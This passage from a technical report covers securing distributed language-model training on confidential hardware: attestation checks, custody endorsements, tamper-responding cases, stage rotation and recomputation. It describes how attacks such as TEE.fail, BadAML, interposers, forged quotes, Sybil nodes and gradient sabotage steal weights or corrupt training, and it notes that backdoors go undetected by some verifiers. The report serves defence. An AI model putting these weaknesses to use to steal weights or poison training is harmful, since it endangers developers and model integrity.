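| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds (virtual TPM) | 0.55 seconds (physical TPM) |
| TDX quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing the measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Sum | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

The total is about 0.6 seconds, which corresponds to the managed version. The bare-metal sum is only a rough estimate because the TDX figure came from a local server, not from Google Cloud. But even if a node stopped training for two seconds every hour to repeat the check, it would lose less than 0.1% of its time.

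Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud providers surveyed, only Google fully supported TDX in both versions. SEV-SNP can't yet support DCEA because it has no runtime registers to compare. Phala's dstack, the toolkit that TEE.fail attacked, now uses a related check on Google Cloud that combines a TDX quote with evidence from Google's virtual TPM.

### Signed statements of ownership

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is much simpler. Each TDX server has a Platform Instance Identity, a number that appears in its attestation evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes how the owner signs a short document linking this number to the owner's name, preferably an internet domain. The verifier checks the signature and compares the number in the document with the one in the evidence. The server needs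 no extra software, but unlike DCEA's bare-metal version, a POE doesn't cover the hypervisor.

Intel doesn't sign these documents. A volunteer could sign a valid, accurate one for a server in a garage, so the developer has to decide whose signatures to accept.

Owners cannot revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements last five years by default. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building and the server would still pass verification. If it leaves at a random point in the endorsement's life, the endorsement remains valid for an average of two and a half more years with Intel's default, or about two weeks if the owner issues a new one every month. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and suggest signing endorsements in batches, so that revoking one certificate cancels a whole batch.

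They also recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands, because this gives it a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't match. A reset is less useful after an attacker has extracted a key. The attacker can keep forging quotes under the old identity and presenting the old endorsement with them until the endorsement expires or someone revokes one of the certificates involved.

The first version of Intel's endorsement generator could only read a server's identity, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum. By July 2026 Intel had open-source tools for signing and checking endorsements, but no cloud provider appears to have started issuing them.

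### Looking up the processor

Google has its own system, which customers can use today. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the verifier takes the processor identifier from Intel's certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's servers. The entry gives the server's location and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number in the quote, so nobody can pass off one virtual machine's quote as another's.

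*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, pointed out that anyone could download Google's firmware, run it in a basement, and get a quote that looked just like one from Google's data centre. The registry closes this gap because the basement processor isn't listed, so its quote fails. A forged quote fails for the same reason. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software, but would prefer POE because any hosting company could use it.

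Microsoft and Amazon already identify their own machines in other ways. Azure's virtual TPMs have certificates from Microsoft, and Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro enclaves. But Nitro doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

The Proof of Cloud registry is for hosts that can't or won't sign anything. It shares its name with the DCEA paper but works differently. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, maintains a database of processors that people have seen in a provider's facility. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a witnessing session with prepared scripts, random challenges and live checks of the TDX quotes. Participants hashed the results to compare them. The pace was slow, with a sixth machine due a few weeks later. The alliance plans to add DCEA's automated checks and then continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the Ritual essay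 appeared in 2026. The registry can cover AMD processors as well as Intel's, and it can revoke a machine, which POE can't do directly.

A developer can also keep a private list of approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues consider more restrictive than checking the location. A company that rents twenty servers can do this easily by recording their twenty identifiers. But the list is only as reliable as the developer's method of collecting the identifiers. If volunteers submit their own, the list proves only that the same processors have come back. That still has some value if the developer also limits the number of nodes per processor.

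| Measure | Who vouches for the machine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider | Research prototype, with a related check in dstack |
| POE | Any owner or hosting company | Format and tools published, no known provider issuing endorsements |
| Google's registry | Google | Available to customers |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Human witnesses | Available, with automated checks planned |
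| Private list | The developer | Available |

### Who may still join

After the 2025 attacks, WireTap's researchers advised networks not to let arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already restricted membership or started to. Secret Network now admits servers on Azure automatically, while other servers need approval or a vote.

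One reader of the essay asked whether its message was that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The question is fair for networks that wanted to avoid trusting an operator. The author replied that TEEs fail when an attacker has the machine, and that a guarded data centre prevents this. The author acknowledges that relying on a few companies is a drawback, and hopes POE will let smaller hosts in more countries vouch for their machines too.

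The reply is right about the hardware, since server TEEs have always relied on the operator for physical security. Lists of approved machines made that dependence visible but didn't create it. But this doesn't help a volunteer with a spare server, because the custody endorsement would name the volunteer, who is the person the developer is worried about. The volunteer could rent a machine in an endorsed data centre instead, but would then be contributing money rather than hardware. Placing the volunteer's own server in a shared data centre would help only if the staff supervised the owner's visits, since customers can usually open their own machines.

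Adding hosting companies also has a drawback when the model is secret. If every node has the whole model, each company that hosts a node is another place the model can leak from.

### Seals and tamper-responding cases

When a machine is outside a guarded building, other evidence is needed to show that nobody has opened it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify such machines by combining attestation with tamper-evident cases and intrusion records, much as Apple does for its AI servers. However, Apple's process doesn't let outsiders verify the hardware independently.

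A numbered seal costs from a few cents to a few dollars. It can show that someone has opened the case, but only to a person who inspects it, and a patient attacker may be able to lift or copy it. Seals help detect tampering during delivery but are nearly useless against a volunteer who is the only person looking at them.

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine wires, and a small battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh. If someone cuts or drills through it, the circuit immediately erases the keys, which leaves any encrypted model or data on the device unreadable.

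FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, has four security levels. Their main physical requirements for hardware are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

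A rating covers only the module the laboratory tested. Installing a Level 4 key-storage card in an ordinary server doesn't protect the server's memory slots, where an attacker would insert an interposer. The enclosure would have to surround the processor and memory as well.

A sealed mesh is impractical for a GPU server. Certified modules at the higher levels often cost thousands of dollars or more, even though they are small and use little power. A server with eight B200 GPUs gives off more than 10 kilowatts of heat, which the mesh would trap. Technicians also have to replace failed parts, and opening the mesh for each repair would erase the keys. A locked room and a custody endorsement are more suitable.

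A field sensor is a much better candidate because it is small, uses little power and rarely needs repair. The main operating problem is false alarms, since cold, vibration or a failing battery could erase the keys. If 1,000 sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the operator has to restore about ten a year. Each sensor should also have its own keys.

The best place to protect a phone's keys is inside the chip. If opening the case erased the keys, replacing a screen or battery would erase them too. Location checks don't suit phones either, because their owners carry them around.

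### Keys from variations in the silicon

No two chips are exactly alike. When a memory cell switches on, tiny manufacturing differences make it more likely to start as a 0 than a 1, or the reverse. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses such differences to regenerate a key whenever the chip needs it, so the chip never has to store the key.

The cells don't always start the same way, so the chip needs error correction. Suppose it represents a key bit of 1 as 11111, and five cells start as 01101. The chip combines the two by XOR and stores the result, called helper data:

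$$11111 \oplus 01101 = 10010$$

Later, one cell starts differently and the chip reads 01001. It combines this with the helper data:

$$01001 \oplus 10010 = 11011$$

Four of the five bits are 1, so the key bit is 1. Someone who reads only the helper data can't work out the key bit, provided the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Real designs use many more cells and better codes.

Some microcontrollers already have a physically unclonable function (PUF), which makes a key harder to extract from a chip that is switched off. It needs neither a battery nor a special enclosure, so it suits phones and sensors. But a PUF wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which recovered Intel's key while the processor was using it. The chip also has to do the signing internally, with protection against power analysis and faults.

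*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year programme to build a chip of this kind, a signing device based on a PUF. The researchers hope that probing the chip would destroy the variations that produce the key. A related project aims to build an entire TEE from open designs that outsiders can inspect. That project still needs a feasibility study, so it won't help anyone choosing servers now.

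### An insider, an implant and a legal order

Custody checks are good at excluding machines in the wrong hands. They are much weaker when someone tampers with a machine in the right place:

| Measure | Technician fits an interposer | Implant arrives with the server | Secret order to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Not detected | Not detected | May reveal a changed hypervisor on bare metal, but not physical tampering |
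| POE, registries and private lists | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Seals | Detected if someone inspects them | Detected only if applied before the tampering | The operator can replace them |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Erases the keys | Helps only if sealed before the tampering | Blocks quiet physical access, but not changes to the host's software |
| Silicon-derived key | Protects the key at rest, not data in memory | Same | Same |

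Physical security makes it difficult for a technician to tamper with a server. Google's data centres have guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and an attacker using TEE.fail's equipment would have to bring it in, connect it to a running server and retrieve the recordings. DDRop is a greater concern because its interposer is small and takes only one short visit to install.

An insider who works on software may not need physical access to the machine. In an attack called BadAML, the host passes configuration tables containing code to a virtual machine, whose kernel runs the code with access to the virtual machine's private memory. TDX can measure these tables, but the Ritual essay found that Google hadn't published signed reference values for them. An insider who controls the endorsements could also sign an endorsement for a server in a basement, which is a reason to keep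 the signing key away from the people who run the machines.

Implants are hard to catch with any of the custody checks because the server is still in the right building. DCEA explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the machine before it arrives. Inspecting the memory slots on delivery is an easy precaution against an interposer, though it won't reveal a malicious chip.

A legal order can force an honest operator to become an attacker even though every custody statement remains true. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of national security letters, which US agencies can issue with a ban on disclosure. These letters cover only certain records, so access to a running server would require a stronger order, which could also be secret.

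The chip maker is another possible target. The essay suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell. Intel's documentation gives some support for this in the case of its servers, stating that its registration service stores the root keys of the platforms it registers. An order to disclose these keys might let an agency forge quotes without touching a machine. The forged quotes could carry the identifier of a server that is in a guarded data centre, so they would also pass a registry check.

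## Limiting the damage when some hardware fails

If a developer uses enough machines, an attacker will eventually compromise some of them, whatever checks they passed before joining. After cataloguing attacks on SGX, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised developers to assume that SGX would break and to plan for the next recovery. The damage depends on what each compromised machine holds and whether another machine repeats its work.

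### Adding nodes

Suppose that 100 nodes each hold the whole model, and that attackers break into each one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The model stays secret only if all 100 hold out, so the chance of a leak is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With ten nodes it would be about 10%, and with a thousand a leak is practically certain.

Correct results become more likely with more nodes. Suppose a broken node returns wrong answers, and the developer gives each task to three nodes and accepts the majority answer. The attacker then needs at least two of the three:

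$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

If each node has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that a majority is compromised is about 0.03% with three nodes and 0.001% with five. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that having more operators repeat the work makes errors easier to expose, but sharing a secret with more operators makes it more likely to leak.

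Splitting the model eases this conflict. Suppose the developer divides it into ten stages and gives each stage to ten nodes. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of a stage's ten nodes is 9.6%, and stealing the whole model requires this for every stage:

$$\left(1 - 0.99^{10}\right)^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-11}$$

The chance of losing all ten stages is about 6 in 100 billion. The chance of losing at least one is still 63%, but the most common loss is a single stage. Adding more copies of each stage weakens the protection. With 100 nodes per stage, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 1%.

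### When failures are not independent

The table compares independent break-ins with two common alternatives. In one, a dishonest owner has 20 of the 100 nodes, placed at random. In the other, an attacker with a stolen attestation key adds 900 false nodes to 100 honest ones.

| Outcome | Independent break-ins | One owner of 20 nodes | One stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak when every node has the whole model | 63% | Certain | Certain |
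| Loss of all ten stages | 6 in 100 billion | 31% | Practically certain |
| Wrong majority among three random nodes | 0.03% | 10% | 97% |

Even a small chance of a shared failure outweighs the risk from independent failures. If a single event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing every node, the risk to the model is about one in a thousand, however many stages there are. A developer therefore gains more from limiting how many nodes share an owner or a processor than from adding another stage.

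### Pieces that stop fitting together

An owner with only a few nodes can still collect every stage by leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculate the chance of success. If the attacker controls a fraction $p$ of the available nodes, each of $S$ stages has $R$ copies, and the network reassigns nodes at random in each of $T$ periods, the chance of having held every stage is

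$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S$$

With ten stages, ten copies of each and $p = 0.1\%$, this passes 99.9% after 1,000 periods.

Their defence is to keep changing the stages, so that pieces taken at different times don't match. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix $V$, and the next begins by multiplying by $U$. At regular intervals, the first node picks a random invertible matrix $M$ and shares it with the second, and they change their parameters:

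$$V \leftarrow VM \qquad\qquad U \leftarrow M^{-1}U$$

The product is still $VU$, so the model as a whole behaves as before. Both nodes then delete $M$.

Suppose $V$ and $U$ are single numbers instead of matrices, with $V$ equal to 6 and $U$ equal to 10, so their product is 60. The first change multiplies $V$ by 2 and divides $U$ by 2, giving 12 and 5. The second does the same with 5, giving 60 and 1. The product is still 60 after each change. But a thief who took the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 12 and 1, whose product is 12. To repair the pair, the thief needs the missing factor of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, that factor would be a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

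The two neighbours do see the latest $M$, so a thief who was present for consecutive changes could bridge the gap between them. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they get a stage. Most current language models also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer, and these tie each stage's parameters to the changes on both sides. The thief then needs every stage within three consecutive periods, and the chance of that is approximately

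$$(T-2)(3pR)^S$$

For the same attacker over a million periods, this is about 5 in 10 billion. The protection depends heavily on the attacker controlling few nodes. With 1% of the nodes instead of 0.1%, the exact version of the formula gives 76%. Long and colleagues recommend letting nodes keep their stages instead of reassigning them each period, which would make the attack harder than these figures suggest.

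They tested what a thief could do with a complete set of mismatched pieces. They treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a stage, applied the changes and joined pieces from different times. The combined model performed about as well as one with random parameters. Retraining it to a reasonable standard took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch, and reaching a stricter standard took about 80%. This is a strong result, but it covers only ordinary retraining, and a cleverer method of realigning the pieces might need less computing.

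One such method would require almost no resources. If the same data passed between two stages at both times, the thief could compare the two sets of activations and solve for the missing matrix. Long and colleagues answer that inputs rarely repeat in a large run, and that checks on activations would expose a node that forced repeats. They don't test this defence.

Training GPT-2 with a change every 100 steps took 1.6% more time and less than 1% more memory, and the model was as good as one trained normally. The method needs a compatible optimiser, which excludes the widely used Adam. All the experiments simulated the network on a single machine.

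Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, that any attacker has far fewer nodes than the model needs, and that nobody uses side channels. The second assumption matters most. Stages taken at the same moment always fit together, so an attacker who fills the network with false nodes gets a working model despite the changes. Each participant must prove that they have a GPU able to run a stage, which makes false nodes more expensive, but an attacker might only need to rent the GPUs briefly.

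### Repeating the work

A majority vote among three nodes triples the cost of training. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way to get the right answer from two nodes as long as one of them is honest:

1. Both nodes do the training and save hashes of its state at intervals.
2. If their results differ, a referee finds the first interval where the hashes disagree. The nodes rerun that interval with more frequent hashes until they have isolated a single step. With 20 hashes at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.
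3. The nodes hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation where they disagree.
4. The referee recomputes that one operation and sees which node was wrong.

The referee can be an ordinary computer, since one operation needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If each node has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, there is a 0.01% chance that both are. That risk is lower than with the majority vote, and this method needs one copy fewer. In a pipeline, nodes with copies of the same stage can check each other without anyone receiving a new piece of the model.

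Checking a random 5% of steps takes much less computation than repeating them all. A node that falsifies every step would falsify 20 on average by the time a check exposed it. This is good enough against someone who skips work to save money, but too slow against some attacks on pipelines, which Dolatabadi and colleagues found can damage a model within a few steps. A node that cheats only once has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

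### When honest GPUs disagree

Comparing hashes works only if honest nodes get identical results, and different GPUs often don't. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format FP16, $(65504 - 65504) + 1$ is 1, but $65504 + (-65504 + 1)$ is 0, because the format can't represent −65503 and rounds it back to −65504.

GPUs add numbers in whatever order is fastest for their design. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which multiplying the same two short lists of numbers produces 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Some rounding rules also differ between generations of Nvidia GPUs and are officially undocumented, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. These differences accumulate during training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training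 by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPUs can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions.

One solution is to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters this way in *OPEN-1B*. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits. But training took about five times as long as with optimised software, even after the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic. Arun and colleagues had measured an overhead of only about 60% with an earlier version of the same software, but the later figure is a better guide to full training runs because it comes from one.

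Badash and colleagues leave the GPU unchanged and imitate its rounding on an ordinary processor. This adds essentially no work for the training node, and it reproduced every matrix multiplication they tried on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. However, the auditor has to know which GPU did the work. The three generations don't include Blackwell, and a training step also includes operations other than matrix multiplication.

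Accepting small differences between results takes less computation. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much honest GPUs differ on each operation and rejected any result outside that range. Running a language model took 0.3% longer, and none of their attempts to hide a false result within the limits succeeded. Up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded with looser limits based only on the theory of rounding. However, they tested finished models. During training, a dishonest node could stay within the limits while pushing the model in the same direction for thousands of steps.

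Using one GPU model for all the copies of a stage, with identical software, avoids most of the problem.

### Faster alarms between stages

Dolatabadi and colleagues place trusted verifiers between the stages to catch damage within a few steps. All activations and gradients pass through a verifier, which compares them with a running average of recent ones. The verifier bans a node after five suspicious messages or one extreme message. A verifier needs only an ordinary processor.

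They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 nodes, with a quarter of the nodes in each stage malicious. The table gives the final error (lower is better), which was 3.82 without any attack:

| What malicious nodes sent | Attackers caught | Error without verifiers | Error with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
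| Random gradients | 100% | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with the sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The verifiers missed the attacks that did little harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues present this as a general property of the method, and the evidence supports them for attempts to ruin training. We can conclude little from it about backdoors, because the tests didn't include them and attackers design them to leave the ordinary error unchanged.

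The method also needs an honest majority in every stage. By the paper's formula, if nodes are assigned at random, a network with ten stages of 100 nodes can have up to 314 malicious nodes among its 1,000 and still have a 99% chance of meeting this requirement. The formula gives no such assurance with only ten nodes per stage. Reliable majorities therefore require more copies of each stage, which makes a leak more likely.

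### Mixing chip makers

Different TEEs tend to have different flaws. *TeeDAO* (2026) therefore spreads secrets over several types, so that breaking some of them isn't enough to expose the secrets, and replaces any that become compromised.

Using hardware from two makers can raise or lower the risk of a leak, depending on how the model is divided among the nodes. Suppose Intel's and AMD's designs each have an independent 5% chance of a complete break during a training run. If every node holds the whole model, using both makers raises the chance that the whole model leaks from 5% to 9.75%, because either break is enough. If Intel nodes hold half of the model's stages and AMD nodes hold the other half, a thief needs both breaks to get the whole model, and the chance falls to 0.25%. A thief with a stolen Intel key could forge only Intel attestation quotes, and so could get only the half held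 on Intel nodes.

The real chance is higher than 0.25%, because TEE.fail exploits a weakness that both designs share. Mixing makers helps more against flaws such as Fabricked, which depends on AMD's security processor. Mixing also doesn't complicate recomputation, as long as the GPUs that do the arithmetic are the same model.

### Expiry and revocation

If a node's credentials last for a day, someone who copies them can use them for at most a day before the network requires a new quote. This doesn't stop a thief who has the attestation key, because they can forge a new quote each day.

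Revocation cancels a key before it expires. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake quotes signed with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. But the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fakes. A developer should therefore fetch a current list before admitting a node, and recheck existing nodes when the list changes.

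Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how to recover from flawed firmware. Intel releases new components, operators install them, and relying parties use attestation to check that the operators have done so. These updates can't repair the memory encryption that the bus attacks exploit.

None of these measures recovers stolen parameters. They only stop the thief from receiving more.

### Returning to a clean model

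If a developer discovers a malicious node, the safe course is to restore a copy of the model saved before the node could have done any harm and train again without that node. Subtracting the node's updates isn't enough, because the honest nodes computed all their later updates from parameters that already included the malicious ones.

Systems built for auditing keep the necessary records. Guo and colleagues' signed records link each update to the final model, so an investigator can see when a node first contributed. Donaghy and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and a hash after every step.

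Suppose the node joined at step 12,340 and the developer discovers the problem at step 15,000. The last clean copy is from step 12,300, so the network has to repeat 2,700 steps, which would take about 21 hours at the speed of Donaghy and colleagues' run. Finding the problem sooner would help much more than saving copies more often, since 100 steps of that run took only 46 minutes.

Saved copies are also a risk, because stages saved at the same step fit together. Anyone who steals a full set has the model, even if the stages have changed many times since. The developer should encrypt each stage's copies with a different key, or keep them all in a guarded building.

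### A design for volunteers' GPU servers

Suppose a developer wants to train a valuable model on volunteers' home servers, each with a confidential GPU. The developer could split the model into ten stages and keep the first and last, along with the verifiers and the referee, on its own guarded machines. No combination of volunteers would then have the complete model. Someone who collected the other eight stages would still have to train replacements for the missing two, though that would probably be much cheaper than training all ten.

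| Layer | Failure it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a current revocation list | Altered software, old firmware, keys known to be stolen | Keys stolen in secret |
| One node per owner and per processor | One owner or stolen key filling the network | Owners who secretly cooperate |
| Four stages for Intel nodes and four for AMD nodes | One maker's flaw exposing all eight stages | Attacks that work on both makers |
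| Changing the stages every 100 steps | Pieces collected at different times | Pieces taken at the same time |
| Running averages between stages | Sabotage that would ruin training within a few steps | Subtle changes |
| Random recomputation by another owner's node | Skipped work, hardware faults, many subtle changes | A single false step, usually |
| Norm clipping and robust averaging among copies of a stage | Large pushes in the updates | A dishonest majority in one stage |
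| Signed records and saved copies | Damage discovered late | Stolen parameters |

Custody endorsements are missing from the table because a server at home can only carry its owner's.

Most of the other layers depend on the limit on nodes per owner, which is also the hardest to enforce. Intel's certificates make it easy to limit nodes per processor, but they wouldn't reveal that someone had bought ten servers and registered them under ten names. Requiring a cash deposit for each node, which the owner loses for cheating, would at least make this expensive.

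Some of the layers also interfere with each other. Changing the stages changes the activations that pass between them, so a verifier's running average is no longer valid unless the verifier applies the same change to it. The verifier must therefore learn each matrix $M$ and reliably delete it. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested with a version of Adam, which Long and colleagues' method doesn't support.

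The extra training time could be modest, at about 20% in total. Asad and Grunseid measured 13% for confidential mode on a dense model, changing the stages adds 1.6%, and recomputing one step in twenty adds 5%. These figures come from separate experiments, so a combined system could well be slower. Exact arithmetic on every node would add far more time than these measures combined, so the developer should use matching GPUs within each stage instead.

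Volunteers with ordinary graphics cards could join a version without attestation. They could read whatever stage of the model they held, and the rule about chip makers would lose its purpose. Splitting the model, changing the stages and recomputing steps would still work, because they don't depend on a TEE.
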